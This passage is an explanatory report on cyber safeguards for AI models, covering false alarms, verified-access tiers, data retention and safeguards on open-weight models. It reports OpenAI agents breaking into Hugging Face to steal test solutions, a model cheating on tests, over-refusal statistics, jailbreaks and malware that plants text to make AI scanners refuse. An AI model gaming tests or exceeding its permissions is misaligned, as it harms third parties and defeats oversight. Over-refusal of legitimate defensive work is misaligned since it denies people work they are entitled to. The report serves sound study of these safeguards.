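The last row is the number of malicious requests blocked divided by the total number blocked. For the strict setting, that is 95 / (95 + 5,000), or just under 2%. The share is this low because the 0.5% false-positive rate applies to nearly a million honest requests, while the 95% detection rate applies to only a hundred malicious ones.

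Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one stops 15 more malicious requests and blocks about 4,500 more honest ones, or 300 for each extra malicious request stopped. The strict setting is better if the malicious request could shut down a hospital and the wrongful block delays a programmer by a minute, but not if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

The averages also don't show whose requests get blocked. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from people doing security work, and 90% of the false alarms fall on those requests. The strict setting would then block 45% of their requests but only about 0.05% of everyone else's. A security team might find the model close to useless even though most users would never notice the safeguard.

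### The safety margin

The safety margin is the band of probably benign requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A provider decides how wide to make its margin by choosing between settings like these. Widening it moves the provider from the lenient setting towards the strict one, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which the company believes can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic wanted to offer the model's other abilities to everyone, so it accepted more false alarms. A novelist or an accountant gets a very capable model and rarely triggers the cyber classifiers, but the false alarms mostly affect security professionals.

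A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifiers, so the people using them may get answers only to requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor ones of this kind.

The company said it expected the blocks to frustrate users. It also promised to reduce the extra false alarms that its post-suspension classifier causes in coding and debugging, but did not say how many there were.

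In its July list for Fable 5, Anthropic also says that blocks on work it classes as benign are likely to be false positives. Blocks on low-risk dual-use requests may be intentional. Users can't tell a mistaken block from an intended one, because the two look the same.

Providers can narrow the margin later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic expected users to see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions, such as how to interpret lab results. If the company is right that the new setting is still safe, most of the earlier biology fallbacks had prevented little harm. The 85% figure doesn't apply to cyber requests, where attack and defence are harder to tell apart.

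### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face ran into hosted models' safeguards while responding to a real intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploaded data. The intruder then collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the public models on the site.

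Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system was carrying out the attack, but not whose it was. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had been taking ExploitGym, an internal test that asks an agent to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face later concluded that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

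The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 actions, and Hugging Face wanted to use AI to make sense of it. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. It used the model to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally expect.

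The July disclosure did not name the hosted models. Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in a second report on 27 July and said they had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Anthropic had classed log analysis and incident response as benign for Fable 5 days before the attack began, so Fable's safeguards were making mistakes by the company's own standard.

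A log of an attack contains the attacker's commands, so a check that reacts to alarming text will flag an investigator who submits the log as readily as it flags the attacker. Hugging Face said the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders in an active incident can't have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without refusing. A month earlier, the Trump administration had restricted Fable 5 because its cyber safeguards seemed too weak.

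Hugging Face itself was more careful, writing that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. Its second reason for this advice was that using a local model meant neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company's own systems. A security team might prefer a local model for that reason alone, even if hosted models raised no false alarms.

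The case shows that false alarms can obstruct real defensive work at a bad moment. Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure how many requests failed or how much time its team lost, so the extent of the harm is unknown. The company was unusually well placed to cope because its business is hosting open-weight models.

### How often it happens

No provider appears to have published a false-positive rate for its cyber classifiers in real use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the nearest figure, Anthropic's statement at the launch of Fable 5 that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That figure isn't limited to cybersecurity and doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. It also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about security.

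A security specialist's experience can be very different. In initial tests, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the security training provider SANS Institute, found that Fable 5 handed his routine incident-response, detection and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8, according to a report from the trade publication CSO that longform.social reposted. He didn't say how often this happened. His account and Anthropic's figure can both be accurate. In the example, the strict setting blocks nearly half of all security work and almost nothing else.

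A provider would find the true rate of false alarms hard to measure, because the text of a blocked request often doesn't show whether it was legitimate. It could start with customers whose identity and work it has already verified and count how many of their requests the default classifiers would have blocked.

The best available measurement comes from a student competition. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal was a mistake. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, summarises the results for the AI company Scale, whose security team did the research:

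| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

Vocabulary had the strongest influence on refusals. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a prompt that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass", even if the task was plainly defensive. This may explain why Hugging Face had trouble with log analysis and the students did not. Hugging Face was submitting thousands of an intruder's commands, while the students' log requests contained little attack language.

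Students who said they had permission were refused more often. When the researchers removed such statements from prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. There is good reason to give these claims little weight, because attackers used cover stories on Claude in 2025. But a student who mentions the competition is no more likely to be a criminal than one who doesn't, so refusing more often when the statement appears makes the safeguard less accurate for this group. Campbell wants providers to establish authorisation through the system itself rather than through the text of the prompt, which is roughly what verified-user programmes try to do.

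These rates measure refusals by the models, not blocks by separate classifiers, and Campbell doesn't say which models the team tested. The research came out in March 2026, before Fable 5. It is good evidence that false alarms are especially common in certain kinds of defensive work, but a company can't use it to predict how often a current hosted model will block its staff.

### The safety penalty

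In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco of Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research arm, generalizes from experiences like these (Bianco, 2026). He points out that most security teams can't afford to build and run the most capable models, so they rely on a handful of providers. When a hosted model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware or explain an exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand. Bianco calls this extra work the safety penalty, and he argues that attackers avoid it by picking a model that doesn't refuse them.

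He thinks that until a few months before he wrote, in August 2026, hosted frontier models were far enough ahead that defenders gained more from them than they lost to refusals. Since then, the newest hosted models have come with tighter guardrails and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders who use hosted models now accept more restrictions for a smaller advantage.

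He proposes "operational sovereignty", meaning that an organisation should have the final say over what its own AI may do. In practice, a security team would record how often its models refuse, and either keep a fallback ready or use a model that never refuses.

Parts of this argument go further than the evidence. Bianco writes that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no delay and stresses how fast the analysis was, although the team presumably lost some time on the blocked requests. The claim that attackers lose nothing is also too strong. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026 belonged to people who wanted Claude's help even though open-weight models were available, and losing that help must have slowed at least some of them.

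Whether blocking requests to a hosted model is worth the false alarms depends on how good the unrestricted alternatives are. If an attacker can download a model that does the job equally well, a block hinders only the people who stay with the hosted model, most of whom are honest. If the hosted model is far better, keeping attackers away from it could be worth thousands of false alarms. Bianco believes the first situation is close, but his case weakens if hosted models lead open-weight models by more in cyber skills than in general reasoning.

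His advice to record refusals is sound in either case. A provider can't easily tell which blocked requests were legitimate, but a security team knows what its own staff were doing, so it can calculate the false-positive rate. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly recommends that a team planning to use a commercial model during an incident test it on real malicious files beforehand.

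### Malware that provokes refusals

Attackers have started trying to cause refusals. Security teams increasingly use language models to scan suspicious files, and a scanner that refuses partway through may never reach the harmful code. ESET, a security company, found a script containing text that does nothing when it runs and seems intended to make an AI scanner stop reading. According to *GuardBreaker*, published on ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used the script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. Researchers have found other text aimed at AI scanners in malicious packages on PyPI and npm, two public collections of reusable code.

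An attacker could cause false alarms deliberately by planting text that triggers refusals in the defender's AI model. The attacker needs no access to the model to try this, though it is unclear whether the technique has ever fooled a scanner in use. Running a local model doesn't necessarily help, because the planted text could trigger its trained refusals too.

The damage from a refusal depends on what the security software does next. If it treats a file that the model wouldn't finish reading as clean, the malware gets through. If it treats the refusal as a warning and sends the file to another tool, the planted text has only made the file more conspicuous. In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, says companies should back up AI analysis with other layers, such as running a suspicious program in isolation and watching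 how it behaves. He adds that some of these layers are cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

### What providers offer instead of a refusal

Providers know that false alarms drive customers away and have tried to make them less disruptive. The most visible attempt is Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal.

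The fallback does give users worse results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the pass rate on the *Agents' Last Exam* benchmark was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the loss exactly. Fable's combined pass rate was 22.0%. If that is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of them, about three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions.

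A fallback also doesn't help if the second model refuses too. Hugging Face had trouble with both Fable and Opus, so being passed from one to the other would have changed little.

Anthropic loosened its rules on source code in July, starting with Claude Opus 5. This removed the most awkward kind of false alarm, in which a model won't help programmers find flaws in their own software. The security company MindFort says Opus 5's classifiers also fire far less often than Fable 5's, although penetration testing remains blocked.

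Complaints have continued since the rules were loosened. In November 2026, the developer ./techtipsy asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. His angry post, *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), points out that criminals don't need anyone's approval. Cornelißen's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reports that he finished the analysis with an EU-hosted copy of GLM 5.3, a newer version of the model that Hugging Face had used. The post drew more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News. It describes one person's experience and doesn't say which Claude model he was using, so we can't tell whether the looser rules failed or didn't apply.

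The developer also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against his own services. The looser rules wouldn't help him with this, because adapting an exploit counts as high-risk dual use no matter who owns the target. Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November, expressly allows security research on systems that the user owns, so Anthropic's classifiers block some work that its policy permits. Under the policy, a block is not in itself a violation, which should ease Delangue's worry about flagged accounts.

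Blocked users can request an adjustment, which is close to an appeal. In April 2026, a blogger who does offensive security work asked Claude Code about new settings in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and a cyber safeguard blocked the question. According to *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), the error message suggested switching to an older model and linked to a form for requesting an adjustment. The blogger got approval for dual-use work a few days later.

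The form leads to Anthropic's verification programme, through which Anthropic decides what a user may do in future, not whether the block was a mistake. Reviewing individual blocks would be more useful to people who don't need wider access and only want an ordinary question answered. The provider could also use the confirmed false positives to retrain the classifier and estimate its error rate, which nobody has published.

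Speed is a harder problem. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so an application that takes a few days might have been approved only after the intruder had gone. Companies can avoid the wait by getting verified in advance, and Anthropic announced plans in August to expand the programme (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A small firm that hasn't prepared before a break-in will have neither a verified account nor a tested local model, and if the fallback model also refuses its requests, its staff will have to read the logs by hand.

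## How do verified users get wider access, and what data must they give up?

The text of a cyber request often doesn't show who is asking or what permission they have, so providers offer trusted access. They check a user's identity and work in advance, then loosen the cyber safeguards on that user's account. In return, they usually want to store what the user sends and search it for signs of misuse.

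Verification can establish that an account belongs to a penetration-testing firm, but not that a particular client has agreed to a particular test. Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the systems will approve every test beforehand, but it has to trust the applicants to keep that promise.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three tiers:

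| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
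| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late in December | None |

Defense Access covers the kind of work hosted models refused to do for Hugging Face in July. A two-day wait is short enough for access to help with the clean-up after a break-in, but not with its first hours. Most hospitals and power companies also belong in this tier, because running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access.

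All three tiers include recent Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards than their Fable counterparts. Every tier keeps the safeguards on biology and the bans described earlier on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and similar activity. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the user limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses the wider access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

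The US government has a role only in the highest tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth "in collaboration with the US government", but does not say whether officials can veto one. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. According to the October version of Anthropic's programme page, members of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos from April 2026, moved into the top tier without needing new approval for current models.

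### What applicants have to prove

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

The evidence of competence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs only one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted document or client reference from the past year. A company with its own red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses) must document its security programme and show that the team is qualified. Anthropic prefers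 sources it can check itself, and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent bug-bounty research. A firm that wants to use the looser models for clients must register each service separately. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished report. By December, Anthropic was also accepting applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It was not yet accepting products that let customers write their own prompts, which makes sense because such products could give unverified people the wider access.

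### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would explore tiered access for people working on cyber defence. By June 2026, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme offered a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 and, for some organisations, a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI later renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into Blue and Red tiers.

Blue is for defensive work, such as malware analysis and incident response. Red adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply for it. Red also gives access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval.

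OpenAI's programme differs from Anthropic's mainly in how much its lower tier, Blue, offers on the strongest models. According to OpenAI's programme page at the end of November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. On the original Astra, Blue users get fewer refusals only if their organisation is approved for Red. The 92% completion rate that OpenAI measured for exploit requests on Astra under Daybreak Blue is therefore a poor guide to what an independent researcher with Blue approval will get.

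OpenAI also makes approved users turn on the looser setting, Daybreak, in its coding app, Codex. Until they do, their requests go through the standard safeguards, so employees don't use a loosened model for ordinary programming by accident. Like Anthropic, OpenAI restricts the standard programme to internal work, and it directs firms with customer-facing services to a separate partner programme.

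Google's Fairwind Program is more selective. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced it on 2 September with more than 650 partners. Google gives priority to governments, critical infrastructure operators, and companies whose technology many others depend on. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in security, and can use it inside CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws in code.

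Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams and must track how employees use the model. They can use it for authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and the programme page mentions no route for individuals. In July, as Google prepared to offer an earlier version of the model to selected partners, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that the company had published no selection criteria. The September announcement names the favoured sectors, but applicants still can't look up what evidence Google would accept as sufficient, whereas Anthropic's applicants can.

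### Who is left out

These rules fit large organisations better than small ones. A freelance penetration tester can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not the tier that covers penetration testing, however good their record is. OpenAI offers individuals Blue but not Red. The restrictions have a purpose, because a company can supervise its staff and revoke their access, while nobody supervises a freelancer this way. But small clients often hire small testing firms, so the restrictions also disadvantage organisations that can't afford anyone else.

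Foreign researchers may also be turned down because of where they work. In October, Anthropic listed reasons for rejecting applicants, including the laws of the country where they operate and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and the FIDO Alliance, which promotes secure sign-in standards, reports that OpenAI is tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

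The worry about compelled access is reasonable, because an honest researcher may have no way to refuse a security agency in their own country. But a rule based on location excludes that researcher no matter what evidence they provide.

Providers say access is widening. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the original 50 or so Glasswing partners as mostly US companies. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more, in the US and abroad. This expansion helps large institutions abroad more than it helps independent researchers.

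Applicants also have little recourse against a wrong decision. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of its guidance that it would sometimes decline eligible applicants by mistake. Declined applicants can reapply after seven days, and someone who is refused a higher tier may still get a lower one. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

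OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. The company once removed Blue access from some individuals because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised, but those users had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of success. Providers have good reason not to tell fraudsters exactly how they detect false identities, but that doesn't explain why people who lost access through OpenAI's mistake should bear the risk of a new application. An independent reviewer could hear such cases without publishing the checks, but neither company offers one on its programme pages.

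### Stolen accounts

A verified account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one because the provider already trusts it. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used a stolen API key for about three weeks. If that key had carried Red Team Access, they could have used it for tasks that the standard safeguards would have blocked.

Biometric Update, a trade publication on identity technology, distinguishes two parts of OpenAI's defence. An outside company, Persona, first checks government ID and other signals to connect the account to a real person. A passkey then protects the account at each later sign-in. For individuals, OpenAI requires at least one passkey that stays on a physical security key and can't be copied to another device. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The passkey setting also turns off password sign-in, so a thief can't sign in with a stolen password.

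Organisations often connect their software to a model with API keys. Anthropic limits these keys to seven days under Defense Access, and from 15 December 2026 the tier no longer allows long-lived keys. Red Team Access requires organisations to turn off long-lived keys, control outgoing network traffic, use company-controlled devices and run background checks on staff. OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered.

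A seven-day limit would have cut the ShinyHunters affiliates' three weeks of access to one week at most, unless they could also steal the replacement keys. None of these measures stops a dishonest employee with legitimate access, and an intruder who controls an approved computer may be able to work from there. Catching either requires looking at what the account is doing.

### Why providers want to keep the data

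By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses after processing a request. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but ZDR rules out most of the offline monitoring described earlier because there are no stored conversations to search.

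Anthropic judged this gap too dangerous for its strongest models. On 9 June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of data retention for Mythos-class models, including Fable, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that classifiers can detect espionage and data-extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. The change affected only organisations with ZDR, since Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans.

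Customers must also accept data retention to join the verification programme, apart from the exemptions described below. The same reasoning applies more strongly here, because a provider that has loosened its real-time checks for a customer depends more on finding misuse afterwards.

Many customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic had expected the policy to be unpopular but considered it essential.

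By default, no Anthropic staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the automated systems flag it, and every access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it longer.

That exception for flagged data will rarely matter for most businesses, but it affects security firms more because their legitimate work looks like an attack. Their conversations about how to break into a client's network are the most likely to be flagged, and so to be stored for longer and read by someone outside the firm. A firm that has promised its clients confidentiality may need their consent before joining the programme.

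### Letting customers hold the logs

Both companies have since proposed to monitor stored conversations without holding them in readable form. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated checks look for patterns across them. If the checks find something, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can still act against the account, and a customer who disagrees can share more information in an appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

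Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar plan that the company drew up with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the activity data in its own cloud account and can hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team now has to staff the alert queue.

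This division of work works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if its credentials have been stolen, and its staff can tell real misuse from an approved test far better than Anthropic can. The arrangement works less well if the customer is the attacker, because the warning goes to the people doing the damage. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI gets at least a category and a severity for each alert. Anthropic can partly compensate by choosing carefully which organisations are eligible.

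Anthropic's system was still not generally available on 2 December. In the meantime, the company has let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention, and these customers can also use the verification programme without retention for internal work. So some organisations have looser real-time checks and no stored record for Anthropic to search. Anthropic said in its announcement that attackers have stolen enterprise customers' credentials and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Exempting large banks with strong security may be a reasonable risk, but the exemption temporarily gives up the protection that Anthropic called necessary in June. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

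OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches differ less than the title of Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) suggests. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention (ZDR), and customers must set up Private Safety Processing for any project that uses ZDR with GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers, after written notice. In one form of withdrawal, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form, and people review it only if the law requires them to. In the other, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag.

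### Buying through Amazon, Google or Microsoft

Many companies reach Claude through a cloud provider they already use, and the choice affects both where their data goes and whether they can get verified access:

| Where the customer uses Claude | Where retained data goes | Verified access in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | All tiers, depending on the plan |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | All tiers |
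| Amazon Bedrock | Stays in Amazon's cloud | Only with an exemption from data retention |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Stays in Google's cloud, but verified users must share data with Anthropic | All tiers |
| Microsoft Foundry | Customer sets retention for each Azure subscription | All tiers |

Amazon offers Claude through two services with different data rules. Claude Platform on AWS handles data the same way as buying from Anthropic. Bedrock can't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the verification programme requires by default, so the only Bedrock customers who can join are those Anthropic has excused from data retention. A security firm without that exemption can't join through Bedrock, even if it is willing to let Anthropic keep its data. Anthropic says it is working to open the programme to other Bedrock customers.

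Customers on Google's platform must accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location they use. A firm that chose Google to keep its prompts in Google's cloud must therefore give that up to get verified access, unless it has an exemption. Microsoft customers with zero data retention need a separate Azure subscription for the models that require retention.

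OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Bedrock, but with older models. At the end of November, OpenAI listed for Bedrock GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber under Red, while direct customers could apply for GPT-6 Cyber.

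## Which safeguards remain once a model's weights are public?

Verified access works only because customers must use the model through the provider. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the provider, so the developer can no longer tighten or loosen restrictions for that person. The effects of refusal training remain in the released model, and whoever runs it can restore some of the other safeguards.

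| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in every unmodified copy, but anyone with the weights can weaken it |
| Classifiers and probes | Only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| Offline monitoring | Only if whoever runs the model keeps logs, which the developer never sees |
| Account bans | Only at services that host the model, and a banned user can download it instead |
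| Patches | Reach only the people who install the new version |
| Withdrawal | Lost for good, because nobody can recall the copies |

The same weights can therefore have very different safeguards depending on where they run. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, also offers them through its own API, where it can check traffic like any other hosted provider. When someone runs GLM on a rented server, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own refusals.

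Some developers also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that such licences can be hard to enforce. The developer often won't know who has the model, and someone who plans to steal data is unlikely to worry about breaking a licence.

### What refusals do on their own

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two cyber tests with very different results.

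In the first, CAISI sent the model 30 single requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or getting around common defences. GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and counted the results from the most effective one for each model. Compliance stayed low, and GLM-5.2's answers often became less detailed.

The second test used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, the Chrome benchmark that Anthropic had used on Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 had up to 300 turns to develop an exploit, and it never refused. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't overtly malicious.

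GLM-5.2 probably learned to react mainly to a stated purpose, which an attacker can leave out. But it isn't clear that the model should have refused the ExploitBench tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic allow exploit development for approved customers, but a developer who publishes weights has to choose one level of refusal for everyone. A strict level would also have made GLM-5.2 less useful to Hugging Face in July.

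CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers switched on and GLM-5.2 without any. This matches what people would encounter in practice, but it means the test doesn't compare the companies' refusal training alone.

CAISI adds that its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only prompts. Someone who hosts a model can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, Anthropic's tests on the next model, GLM-5.3, showed that people with the weights can remove refusals cheaply and with little loss of ability.

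For some tasks, an open-weight model may have few safeguards to remove. Irregular, an AI security company, ran the official release of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that refusals hardly interfered with testing. Most of the refusals concerned reverse engineering, which defenders need at least as much as attackers do.

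Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The 100% figure comes from a modified copy of GLM-5.3, and outsiders can't modify Claude in the same way. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so this comparison deserves more caution than CAISI's, though Irregular's result points the same way.

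### Filtering the training data

Developers have the most control before they publish the weights. AISI thinks several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination, though none guarantees safety.

Developers can remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data. Refusal training teaches a model not to share what it has learned, but leaves the knowledge in the weights. If filtering works, the model never learns the material, so weakening its refusals reveals much less. Someone who found the missing documents could still train the model on them or paste them into a prompt.

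Filtering training data is probably harder for cyber than for biology because attackers rely heavily on ordinary programming knowledge. The code a data thief needs to upload files also appears in many backup tools, and removing all such code would make the model a poor programming assistant. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous are a much smaller part of biology, and few customers would miss them.

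A model can also gain cyber skills after it has learned from those documents. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model shares the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of its gains to post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Z.ai writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during this stage. Filtering hacking manuals out of the original data might have slowed this growth, but the model could still have learned much of what an attacker needs by practising writing and fixing code.

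These are only reasons to expect a difference. To measure it, researchers would need to filter both subjects out of otherwise identical models and see how much of each skill was left.

### Leaving cyber skills out

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company's account of an unexpected gain is therefore incomplete. It could have left out that practice, even if general coding work would have produced some cyber ability anyway.

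Other Chinese developers have since reduced their models' cyber functions before release. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent did this with Hy4 and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both releases followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools capable of certain attacks. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities would reach a point where they could do real harm.

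Ding and Anderson give no test results for either model, so it is unclear how much ability the companies removed or how easily someone could train it back in. They also write that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are better at defence and worse at attack. If true, that would be a considerable achievement, because attack and defence share so many skills.

Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well. He added that no current method can eliminate a model's risk.

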